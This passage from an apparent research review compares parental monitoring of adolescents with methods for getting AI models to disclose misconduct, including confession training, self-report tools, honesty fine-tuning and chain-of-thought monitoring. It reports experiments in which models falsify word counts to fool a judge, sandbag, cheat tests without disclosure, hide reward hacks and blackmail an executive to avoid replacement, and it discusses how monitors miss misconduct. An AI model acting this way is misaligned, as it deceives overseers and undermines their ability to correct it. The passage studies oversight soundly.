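| More parental control | Less delinquency | −0.06 and −0.06 |
| More solicitation | No detectable change in delinquency | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| More solicitation | More disclosure | 0.17 and 0.16 |

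The results give both sides of the dispute some support. Increases in disclosure preceded decreases in delinquency. A stable trait that makes some adolescents both more open and less delinquent cannot explain this. Delinquency also reduced later disclosure, as expected if adolescents with something to hide talk less. Within families, rules had a small link with less delinquency. Comparing families with one another would have hidden this link, because families with more rules on average did not have significantly less delinquent children.

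The results for solicitation partly support Fletcher and colleagues' argument that parents can encourage disclosure. When parents asked more than usual, their children told them more the following year. Asking could then reduce delinquency by increasing disclosure, but the effect would be small, at about −0.03 over two years (the product of the two coefficients, 0.17 and −0.16). Kapetanovic and colleagues found no direct link between asking and later delinquency.

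An earlier within-family study by Keijsers seems to conflict with this. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, Keijsers found that delinquency was lower when disclosure was higher, but that changes in neither disclosure nor parental control predicted later changes in delinquency. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the study, with 309 adolescents, may have been too small to detect such effects.

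The figures from the study of 1,515 adolescents allow a rough check. Before standardization, the coefficient for disclosure was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.018. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, and this estimate was 4.3 standard errors from zero. With 309 adolescents, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large, which would put the same estimate just under two standard errors from zero, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. An otherwise identical study of Keijsers's size would therefore fail to detect a real effect of this size about half the time. It would miss the weaker effect of parental control more than four times in five.

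Keijsers's null result is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of disclosure. The Swedish result isn't settled either, since it hasn't been shown to hold in a second large sample. The coefficient for parental control is especially fragile because it is only about two standard errors from zero. A third of the adolescents had also left the Swedish study by the third year, and they had started out slightly more delinquent and less open than those who stayed.

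The method also does not remove influences that change over time. If Anna makes new friends who shoplift, she may tell her parents less one year and start stealing the next. The analysis would show a fall in disclosure followed by a rise in delinquency, but the friends would have caused both.

Pelham and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by measuring more often. In their 2023 study, 8,780 young Americans completed up to seven surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, usually 5 to 11 weeks apart, which left less time for them to change friends or neighborhoods between surveys. School closures, parents working from home, and other effects of the pandemic also disrupted families for reasons that had little to do with the children's character. When adolescents who had not been using substances reported that their parents knew less and were less involved than before, they were 18% more likely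 to start reporting use. When adolescents who had been using reported that their parents knew more and were more involved, they were 6% more likely to stop. Adjusting for several other things that had changed did not weaken these links.

The study provides little evidence about monitoring itself, because its four questions again mix knowledge, disclosure and family closeness. They covered how often parents knew where the adolescent was, whether the adolescent knew how to reach them, whether they talked about plans for the day, and how often they ate dinner together. The analysis also compared changes over the same interval, so substance use may sometimes have come first. A boy who starts drinking with friends will probably talk less about his plans, and his parents will less often know where he is.

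### Deterrence without detection

Monitoring can also work by deterrence, even if it never detects anything. An adolescent may avoid trouble because her parents might find out.

A girl has 50 chances in a year to go to parties that her parents have forbidden. If they never check on her, she goes to all 50 and they discover 15. If they sometimes check her location, she stays home on 20 of those evenings because they might be looking. She goes to the other 30 parties, and they discover 9. Her parents detect 30% of the parties she attends in both cases, so checking would seem to achieve nothing if they looked only at that rate, even though it kept her from 20 parties. An AI developer who judged a monitor only by the share of misconduct it caught would likewise overlook any misconduct it deterred.

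Monitoring might prevent trouble in ways other than deterrence. *Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* (Pelham, Patel and colleagues, 2024) proposes nine mechanisms, grouped under managing behavior, controlling the situations that adolescents enter, and strengthening the relationship. For instance, parents who learn that there will be alcohol at a party can refuse to let their child go, which works whether or not the child fears being caught.

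In *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?*, Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024) tested two explanations against each other in a survey of 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15. One was that parents who monitor more catch their children more often and can therefore punish them. The other was that monitoring stops adolescents from using substances in the first place.

To test the first explanation, the researchers looked at adolescents who had used substances and asked whether parents who monitored more were more likely to know about it. Monitoring did not appear to raise the chance of being caught. The odds ratios for parental awareness ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, and none differed significantly from 1, the value at which the odds of awareness do not depend on monitoring.

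For the second, they asked adolescents whether they had ever planned to use substances, or had a chance to, but didn't because their parents got in the way or would have found out. If every occasion the adolescents reported had led to use, the share of the sample using substances would have been 1.4 times as high.

*Parental monitoring deters teen substance use* (Dolan, 2024) reports that only 3.6% of the sample, about 160 adolescents, had used a substance in the past 30 days, and that 31% of those users, roughly 50, thought their parents knew. With so few cases, the survey could easily have missed a modest improvement in detection. The adolescents were also reporting what they believed their parents knew, so a mother who had found a vape and kept quiet about it would count as unaware.

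The measure of monitoring also had the same limits as in the 2023 study. According to Dolan, it covered whether parents knew where their children were, how easily the children could reach them, conversations about plans, and family dinners. It did not cover searching bedrooms or checking phones. The null result therefore applies to parents who are generally informed and involved. It gives little reason to think that a parent who searches for evidence would fail to find any.

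The 40% increase would raise Dolan's figure for substance use from 3.6% to about 5% of the sample, or by about 65 adolescents. Parents would therefore have stopped about 29% of those who would otherwise have used something. That is a large effect for parents who, by this measure, were no better at detecting use.

But the estimate depends on adolescents knowing what they would have done. Someone who turned down a cigarette may have disliked the smell and only later decided that her parents were the reason. The estimate also assumes that every chance to drink would have led to drinking, even though an adolescent can have the chance without intending to take it. The estimate could also be too low, because an adolescent who avoids parties with alcohol for fear that his parents will find out may not remember a particular time they stopped him. The question also combined parents who got in the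 way with parents who would have found out, so part of the 40% may come from obstruction rather than fear of discovery. A stronger test would vary how visibly parents check on their children and measure substance use directly, rather than ask adolescents what they would have done.

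## Training a model to report its own misconduct

Parents can encourage disclosure by asking questions and responding warmly, but they cannot train a child to confess, as AI developers can try to do with a model. If the training works, developers may learn of misconduct that would otherwise stay hidden, and not only from the models with the least to disclose. But training can only bring out information that the model has.

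### What a model can know about its own conduct

After finishing a task, a model can usually still read its own commands and answers, but an outside monitor could read them too. A self-report is more valuable if the model can also introspect, that is, report on its internal processing without inferring it from what it wrote. The text alone may not show, for instance, whether a wrong answer was deliberate.

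In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether the next number they gave in a series would be odd or even. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of its own behavior raised its average accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

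The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, a model from Meta, using examples of Llama's behavior. Although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, Llama, with the same training, predicted itself more accurately by 17 percentage points. This suggests that Llama could draw on information about itself that was not in those examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in predictive accuracy for other reasons, such as their training data. Binder and colleagues have a partial answer. When they changed a model's behavior through further training, its predictions followed the new behavior. But they had no such success with harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

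A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether it notices. While a model processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and added them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated exchange. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

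Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of how a model reports its own conduct. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. Opus 4.1 normally disowned the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added activations for "bread" to the earlier part of the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The claim that the word was intentional was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

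The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), explaining to a model how it might access its earlier internal states raised its detection of injected concepts to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6%.

In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues reported a much higher success rate in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting, the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they introduced the disturbance a few layers further into the network, which is a reason to interpret the higher figure cautiously.

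The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. It was right 99.1% of the time. Even on a network not yet trained on text, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace in the activations, so a model could locate it without any general ability to examine its own reasoning.

Models do poorly when asked about their habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the same models answered the same questions about capable AI agents in general, the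 correlation was 0.28, so they seem to have relied on a general theory of how AI systems behave. They also flattered themselves, predicting rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that the most capable models do have privileged access to how they tend to respond. But it found that success did not readily carry over from one model or task to another.

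Predicting one's behavior is harder than reporting it afterward. A girl may badly misjudge what she would do at a party and still know what she did there. Blandfort and Pawar's results are therefore a good reason not to ask a model whether it would cheat, but a weaker reason not to ask whether it just cheated.

Lack of knowledge does seem to limit such reports, however. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes almost all the misconduct that its trained confessions missed to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This encouraging result suggests that deliberate concealment was rare, but it is hard to establish what a model knew. When Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used another model to recheck which false answers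 in their data counted as lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

### How confession training works

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a user's request. The usual reward for this answer combines several goals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message requests a report on the answer. The model must list every explicit and implicit instruction that applied, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
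3. A separate reward model, meaning a model that scores outputs during training, judges the report for honesty. It looks at whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
4. That score affects only the report. If the model admits that it cheated, it earns the reward for honesty and keeps whatever the cheating earned.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an opening sentence of 11 words and put "(12)" after it, apparently to satisfy a judge that would not count. In its confession, the model listed the word counts as an instruction it had not followed.

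The fourth step is there because penalizing admissions could teach a model to conceal misconduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

The honesty judge does not need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved. This is a major advantage, because a developer who already knew could penalize the misconduct directly. It also lets developers add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as special tests of honesty.

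### When honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

But if a model can fool the judge of its main answer, it might also fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because an honest confession is easier to produce than a convincing lie.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. A model that maximizes its reward will use the trick. Suppose it must then write a confession, and a false denial would also fool the judge 50% of the time. Admitting the trick is easy, even though the task was hard, because the model can point to the line of code that does it and the judge has to check only that line instead of the whole program. If the judge accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, the model gets more reward on average by being honest.

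In general, training favors honesty about misconduct when a > d, where a is the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and d is the probability that it accepts a false denial. Training can therefore favor honesty even when the judge is easy to fool, as long as the truth is even easier to demonstrate. The invented figures below show how the balance can change.

| Situation | Honest admission accepted (a) | False denial accepted (d) | Training favors |
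|---|---|---|---|
| The model can point to an obvious trick | 90% | 50% | Admission |
| The misconduct leaves little trace | 90% | 95% | Denial |
| The judge distrusts admissions that it cannot verify | 40% | 50% | Denial |

The second row is the most worrying for an overseer. Barak and colleagues expect models to confess best to egregious and intentional misbehavior, because it gives them the most evidence to present. Other monitors would also be most likely to catch that kind. When misconduct is so subtle that the judge finds nothing wrong with a report that doesn't mention it, the model may have no incentive to admit it.

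If the judge accepted every admission as true, a model could earn the reward by confessing to things it had not done. The argument also does not help if the model is unaware of its misconduct, because it has no honest admission to make.

Even when a is well above d, the argument covers only which habit training will strengthen. It does not guarantee that a model will keep that habit in situations unlike those in training, or that a model with a strong reason to deny misconduct will confess after training ends.

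### What the confession experiments found

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge. The model had to follow instructions about the number of words in each sentence, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, so the judge became less accurate at spotting broken instructions in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but those became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

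This is the best evidence for the argument, because the model had the opportunity to fool the judge twice. It is also a favorable case, because even a poor judge can probably confirm a confession that a sentence has 11 words instead of 12. A subtle security flaw would be harder to confirm.

OpenAI also tested the model on a range of evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior, including violations of instructions, cheating on tests and made-up facts. The average rate of false negatives was 4.4%. OpenAI describes this as the probability that the model breaks its instructions and then does not confess, so it is a share of all answers. The miss rate as defined earlier is a share of the misconduct alone, so it must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had broken its instructions in half of its answers, and 17.6% if it had done so in a quarter. A model that rarely misbehaved could have a low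 rate of false negatives even if it never confessed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When an answer contained the misbehavior being tested, the trained model was much more likely to state that the misbehavior had violated a specific instruction. Before training, it had often said it was unsure whether the misbehavior had happened. Training made little difference when the misbehavior was absent, because the untrained model already tended to deny it correctly or not mention it.

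Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it more often failed to identify the sandbagging in its confessions. Barak and colleagues read these confessions and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to submitting incorrect answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

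Barak and colleagues present this as only an apparent regression, which is fair if the aim is to find wrong answers. But someone trying to catch hidden behavior most needs to know the reason, which is missing. An overseer who learns only that some answers were wrong may conclude that the model is less capable than it is, which is the impression that sandbagging creates.

Another limitation is that a confession follows a fixed structure. Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to the questions we ask "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". A chain of thought has no such structure, and in many of OpenAI's tests of monitorability, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. But many of those tests concerned the influence of a hint or bias on an answer, so they were not well suited to confessions of wrongdoing. Confessions also worked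 when the model had answered without a chain of thought, which would make them useful if future models reason less readably.

OpenAI describes all this as a proof of concept, with relatively little data and computation behind it.

### Reporting misconduct while it happens

A confession comes after the answer, and by then an agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise an alarm during the misconduct.

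The researchers gave the agents a tool called report_scheming alongside their usual ones, such as those for running commands. They then set up 45 artificial work environments in which the agent had a main task from a user and secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. They used the agent's own attempts to produce about 400 pairs of contrasting examples for each model, inserting a call to the reporting tool next to each step the agent had taken toward the side task. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on its examples, meaning they trained it further on this comparatively small set.

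This training has a different aim from confession training. Lee and colleagues wanted the agents to call the tool automatically whenever they misbehaved covertly, but did not aim to make them honest or change their goals. They expected this narrow habit to be easier to train than general honesty.

They tested the agents in 15 new environments that involved writing code, administering computer systems and doing office work. The typical test needed about twice as many steps as the typical training example. Their main measure was the share of attempts in which the agent completed the side task and nobody detected it:

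undetected successful misconduct = P(success) × P(undetected, given success)

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Training did not stop the agents from misbehaving. If GPT-4.1 still completed the side task in about 56% of attempts, it failed to report about 11% of those successes. The same calculation gives about 42% for GPT-4.1 mini and 22% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the method worked far better on some models than on others.

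Lee and colleagues compared self-reporting with an equally capable monitor, a second copy of GPT-4.1 that checked the agent's actions for misconduct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is higher than developers usually accept, the monitor left more misconduct undetected than self-reporting did. This remained true when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning, and when the researchers had trained it on the same examples as the agents. The self-reporting agents hardly ever raised a false alarm.

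The comparison supports the idea that an agent can supply information that an equally capable observer lacks. Monitors missed 38% to 46% of the misconduct that agents reported. If an agent secretly favors one airline, each expensive booking may look normal by itself, but the agent has the instruction that explains the pattern. Self-reporting did especially well on such tasks. Monitors did as well as self-reporting or better when a single step, such as downloading malware, revealed the misconduct.

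Neither method withstood deliberate attack when used alone.

Training agents to ignore harmful secret instructions also reduced undetected misconduct, but their compliance with harmless instructions fell from 97% to 4%. Training agents to report misconduct apparently does less damage to their ordinary usefulness.

### Other ways to train honesty

Researchers have tried several other methods, which differ in which part of the model they change and which examples they use. Two of them train an adapter, a small set of extra values that developers can switch on or off without changing the original model.

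| Method | What training changes | Training examples | Hidden behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report fine-tuning | The model itself | Factual answers, half of them wrong, each followed by a truthful statement about whether the answer was correct | Secret objectives in an agent's instructions |
| Honesty fine-tuning | The model itself | Honest answers despite instructions to deceive, and admissions of earlier deception | Statements that the model has learned or been told to make despite knowing better |
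| Split Personality Training | An adapter that stays off until the model has answered | Critical reviews of the model's own answers on a range of topics | Tricks that the model had learned to use and deny |
| Introspection adapters | One adapter that works on many versions of a model | Descriptions of habits that researchers had trained into hundreds of versions | Habits that 56 models had learned not to admit |

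Self-report fine-tuning generalizes surprisingly far from very simple examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. They then tested it as an agent that was given a secret objective, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told to keep it confidential. When asked about hidden objectives, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

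Li and colleagues also examined why this works. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model only to admit wrong answers that somebody else had written into the conversation. The model had to learn to produce the wrong answers itself and then admit them. They also tried questions so difficult that the model consistently got them wrong without knowing it. Training it to call those answers false, which they were, did little for its later honesty, while training it to say what it believed worked much better. Admissions in the training examples may therefore teach a model little about honesty unless they match what it knows.

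The experiment is significantly limited as a test of whether a model will report its own conduct, because the model admitted what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had done it. Training also reduced how often the model obeyed system instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61%. The model may therefore have become more open partly because it was less inclined to follow instructions, including the instruction to keep a secret. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, but recommend future tests in which honesty does not require disobedience.

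Honesty fine-tuning uses more direct examples and aims at truthful answers in general. Anthropic tested it in November 2025 on a varied set of dishonest models. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, reports that it raised honesty from 27% to 65%, a large improvement, but about a third of the answers were still not honest.

Split Personality Training leaves the original model unchanged. After the model answers, its developers switch on an adapter trained to review the answer honestly, and they hide the review from the original model. Because the adapter is off while the model answers, making the adapter more likely to flag problems cannot make the model less useful.

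*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) tested this on a version of Llama that exploited invented flaws in its reward system. For instance, it inserted countries' populations into answers where they were irrelevant, because it had learned that this would score well. It had also learned never to admit to exploiting the flaws. The model denied every instance without the adapter, but with it identified 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 96%. An ordinary copy of Llama that reviewed the same answers caught only 46.1% of the affected ones, for an overall accuracy of 72%.

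The adapter did equally well when its training excluded every topic related to reward hacking, so it had apparently learned something more general than how to spot one kind of trick. But it was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless it was trained on them specifically. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it internally as false, in which case the adapter would have nothing to report.

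The 96% figure comes from a single, rather unusual test. Researchers had created the habit partly by training the model on documents that described the invented flaws, so the model had already seen the misconduct described in words. A model that learns a bad habit through trial and error may have no such description.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found signs of this limit. An AI investigator using their adapter identified a model's hidden habit in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. With the adapter, a model much like the one that Dietz and colleagues used reported 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2 without it. Its reports never included the objective that connected the habits, which was to score well with the reward system. The adapter also worked less well on habits that a model already had before the adapter's training began. In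 a test of two such habits, correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. A developer checking its main model, and not just later versions of it, would face this weaker performance.

### Misconduct that nobody planted

In many of these experiments, researchers told the model to misbehave or trained the misconduct into it. This makes the results easy to score, but it also gives the model an unusually clear account of what it is hiding. In ordinary use, an agent may start cheating because the task is hard, without any instruction that describes the cheating.

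Results from instructed cases can be misleading, as research on lie detectors shows. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examined detectors that look for signs of lying in a model's activations. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 on lies the model was instructed to tell, but from 0.53 to 0.72 on lies it told without instruction.

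This weakness was not visible in the overall scores, 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, because spontaneous lies were rare in the data. They were 271 of 2,979 lies for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. The result shows that success at detecting instructed lies is poor evidence of success at detecting spontaneous ones. It leaves open whether confessions fail in the same way, because these detectors do not rely on what a model says about itself.

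Another problem with planted dishonesty is that training a model to say something false may also change what it believes, in which case it is mistaken and has nothing to confess. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* (2026) that many models built for this research do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier successes and failures hard to interpret. They built 13 models that deny their hidden behavior when asked directly but reason explicitly about it in the chain of thought, which shows that they know about it.

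In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues reported the most discouraging result on less artificial lies. They collected lies that models told in 12 kinds of situation, such as when they were under pressure to protect a client's reputation or a user disagreed with them. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than without the fine-tuning.

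This conflicts with the broad generalization that Dietz and colleagues found, possibly because Hopkins and colleagues trained the model to give a one-letter answer, whereas the adapter learned to write a reasoned review. The lies also differed, and some may not have been lies in the full sense. In one case, the model picked a wrong answer because it was marked with a star, then justified its choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause.

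Models were also better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering the same question about themselves. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected lies almost perfectly without special training. So for lies that are visible in a conversation, a capable outside reader may work better than training the model to confess.

Other evidence from uninstructed cases is more favorable. Chinese developers train some of their models to censor political subjects, so researchers can study dishonesty that they did not have to create. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the information. Fine-tuning them for honesty on unrelated topics made them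 more truthful. When the researchers asked a model to judge its own answers, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But no technique they tried removed all the falsehoods.

Lee and colleagues also tested their reporting agents without instructions to misbehave. In these tests, an agent managing a company's email discovered that an executive wanted to replace it and had an opportunity to respond by, for example, blackmailing him or leaking confidential information. The agents had been trained to report only instructed misconduct, but they also reported misconduct in these cases, and did so more reliably when trained on more examples. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, although the scenarios were still artificial and the misconduct was flagrant. The objection also applies only partly to OpenAI's word-count experiment, because the model learned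 to write false counts during training without being told to.

Everyday cheating is more ambiguous than blackmail. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) reports an experiment much like Ghosh's, with 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. For example, a specification might require the agent to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, while one test required the opposite. Nobody suggested cheating, and the instructions told the agent to follow the specification. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%.

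Two Claude models never cheated. One of them was Sonnet 5.5, which had often cheated in Ghosh's exercises, so cheating rates depend on the details of the setup. The instructions may also have been confusing, because they counted the task as done only when every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, these five models and two others never cheated in a total of 280 attempts.

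Confusing instructions can explain why an agent made the wrong choice, but not why it failed to disclose it. The three models that cheated noted the conflict between the specification and the test in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. In these tasks, the chain of thought therefore already contained most of what the final reports left out. Ozer and Nti did not test confession training, so it is unknown how much it would close the gap between reasoning and disclosure.

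## Reading a model's chain of thought

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's reports can read its chain of thought instead. Like reading a diary, this is partly surveillance, because the overseer doesn't have to ask, and partly disclosure, because the overseer learns only what the model wrote down.

A girl who would never tell her parents about a party may describe it at length in her diary, because she is writing for herself. If her parents read it, they could learn things she wouldn't tell them however often they asked. But if she suspected they were reading it, she might leave the party out.

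A chain of thought is informative for a similar reason. Barak and colleagues point out that only what the model finds useful for its task shapes its reasoning, so it gains little by making that reasoning look innocent. It also gains nothing by making its reasoning complete, so it may leave out facts it doesn't need for the task.

A chain of thought is better evidence than a diary in one respect. A teenager can go to a party without writing about it, but a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word, so it may have to work through a hard problem in writing. The model is like a girl who has to write down the route to the party because it involves two bus changes and she can't remember them. Her parents may find the note. But if the misconduct takes little reasoning, the model doesn't need to write any of it down, just as the girl wouldn't need directions to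 a party next door.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's chain of thought as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. According to TNW (2026), about 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Five conditions for relying on the reasoning

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must all hold before an overseer can rely on a model's reasoning. The table gives one way each condition can fail and a test for it.

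| Condition | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work | The network solves the problem internally and writes little or nothing | Give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and details of the model's design |
| People can read it | The text drifts into a compressed shorthand | Rate how easily a person can follow it, from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The text justifies an answer that the network had already settled on | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
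| A monitor can use it to catch harm | The monitor accepts the model's argument that an action was allowed | Stage harmful behavior and count how much of it gets past the monitor |
| It adds to what actions show | A monitor does just as well without it | Compare monitors that can and cannot read it |

A failure early in the list undermines all the conditions after it. For instance, if the text is unfaithful, even an excellent monitor will be reading an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman do not claim that the list is complete, but every failure they found in the research literature violates at least one of the conditions.

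The first condition can fail gradually if a model keeps writing out its reasoning but relies on the text less and less. An outsider who saw only the text might not notice, which is why Davies and Bearman also want outsiders to see details of the model's design. Some experimental models reason in internal states without producing text, but nobody has confirmed that a leading commercial model works this way.

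Readability is easier to check, because anyone can see when text is unreadable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate other models' reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on difficult problems. However, a made-up justification could also score high on both measures, because it would be easy to follow and would lead to the same answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend the method only as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

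Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. Planting a hint can reveal that the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it had already reached. The text may instead be scaffolding, meaning that the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words do not describe that computation. To test for this, researchers delete or change part of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model was relying on those words. A model could also use steganography, hiding information in its choice or order of words. To look for this, researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader could not see.

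### Planting a hint

Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They then ask the same questions with an added note that a professor favors a particular option. In 200 cases, the model switches to the professor's option. The researchers read the reasoning in those 200 cases and find that it mentions the note in 80, or 40%. They ignore the other 800 questions because a note that didn't change the answer doesn't help explain it.

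Models also change their answers by chance. If 20 of the 200 would have switched without the hint, the hint explains only 180, and the share that mentions it is closer to 44%. To reduce this noise, OpenAI filters the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September. It reports no result when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

OpenAI found clear examples of unfaithful reasoning in Astra. In one test with health questions and another on destructive actions, a planted change shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale", even when the model reasoned at length. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra acknowledged the planted change in the health questions more often in its final answers but was less open about it in its reasoning.

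Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits of its own models also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in the more powerful models.

These results suggest that a model's chain of thought can't be relied on to fully explain its answers, but they are less informative about deliberate misconduct. A hint can sway an answer without the model having to work anything out, so its influence may not appear in the text, and the model may be unable to report it. Cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment noted the faulty test in their reasoning 95% of the time.

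Google DeepMind has measured more directly how often a model cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small experimental training run. At the start, the model's reasoning did not mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, and this share rose to 36.4% once training had put pressure on the text. Even before that pressure took effect, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had little chance of catching about one hack in nine. These figures come from a single run and may not hold for other models or other kinds of misconduct.

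### Testing whether a monitor can use the text

Reasoning that mentions misconduct is useful only if a monitor notices it. OpenAI tests this with three types of evaluations that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with a label from a separate grader.

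| Type of test | Question for the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did a change that researchers made to the task influence the answer? | They add a hint |
| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A math problem can be solved only with certain theorems |
| Outcome-property | Does the result have a particular property? | The model's code may cheat its tests |

Outcome-property tests are the most relevant to an overseer looking for hidden behavior, because their questions can be directly about misconduct. An average over all three test types combines these results with results on more academic questions, such as which theorem the model used.

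OpenAI summarizes the results with a metric called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. The true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it clears, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, its g-mean² is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, because one of its rates is 0. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

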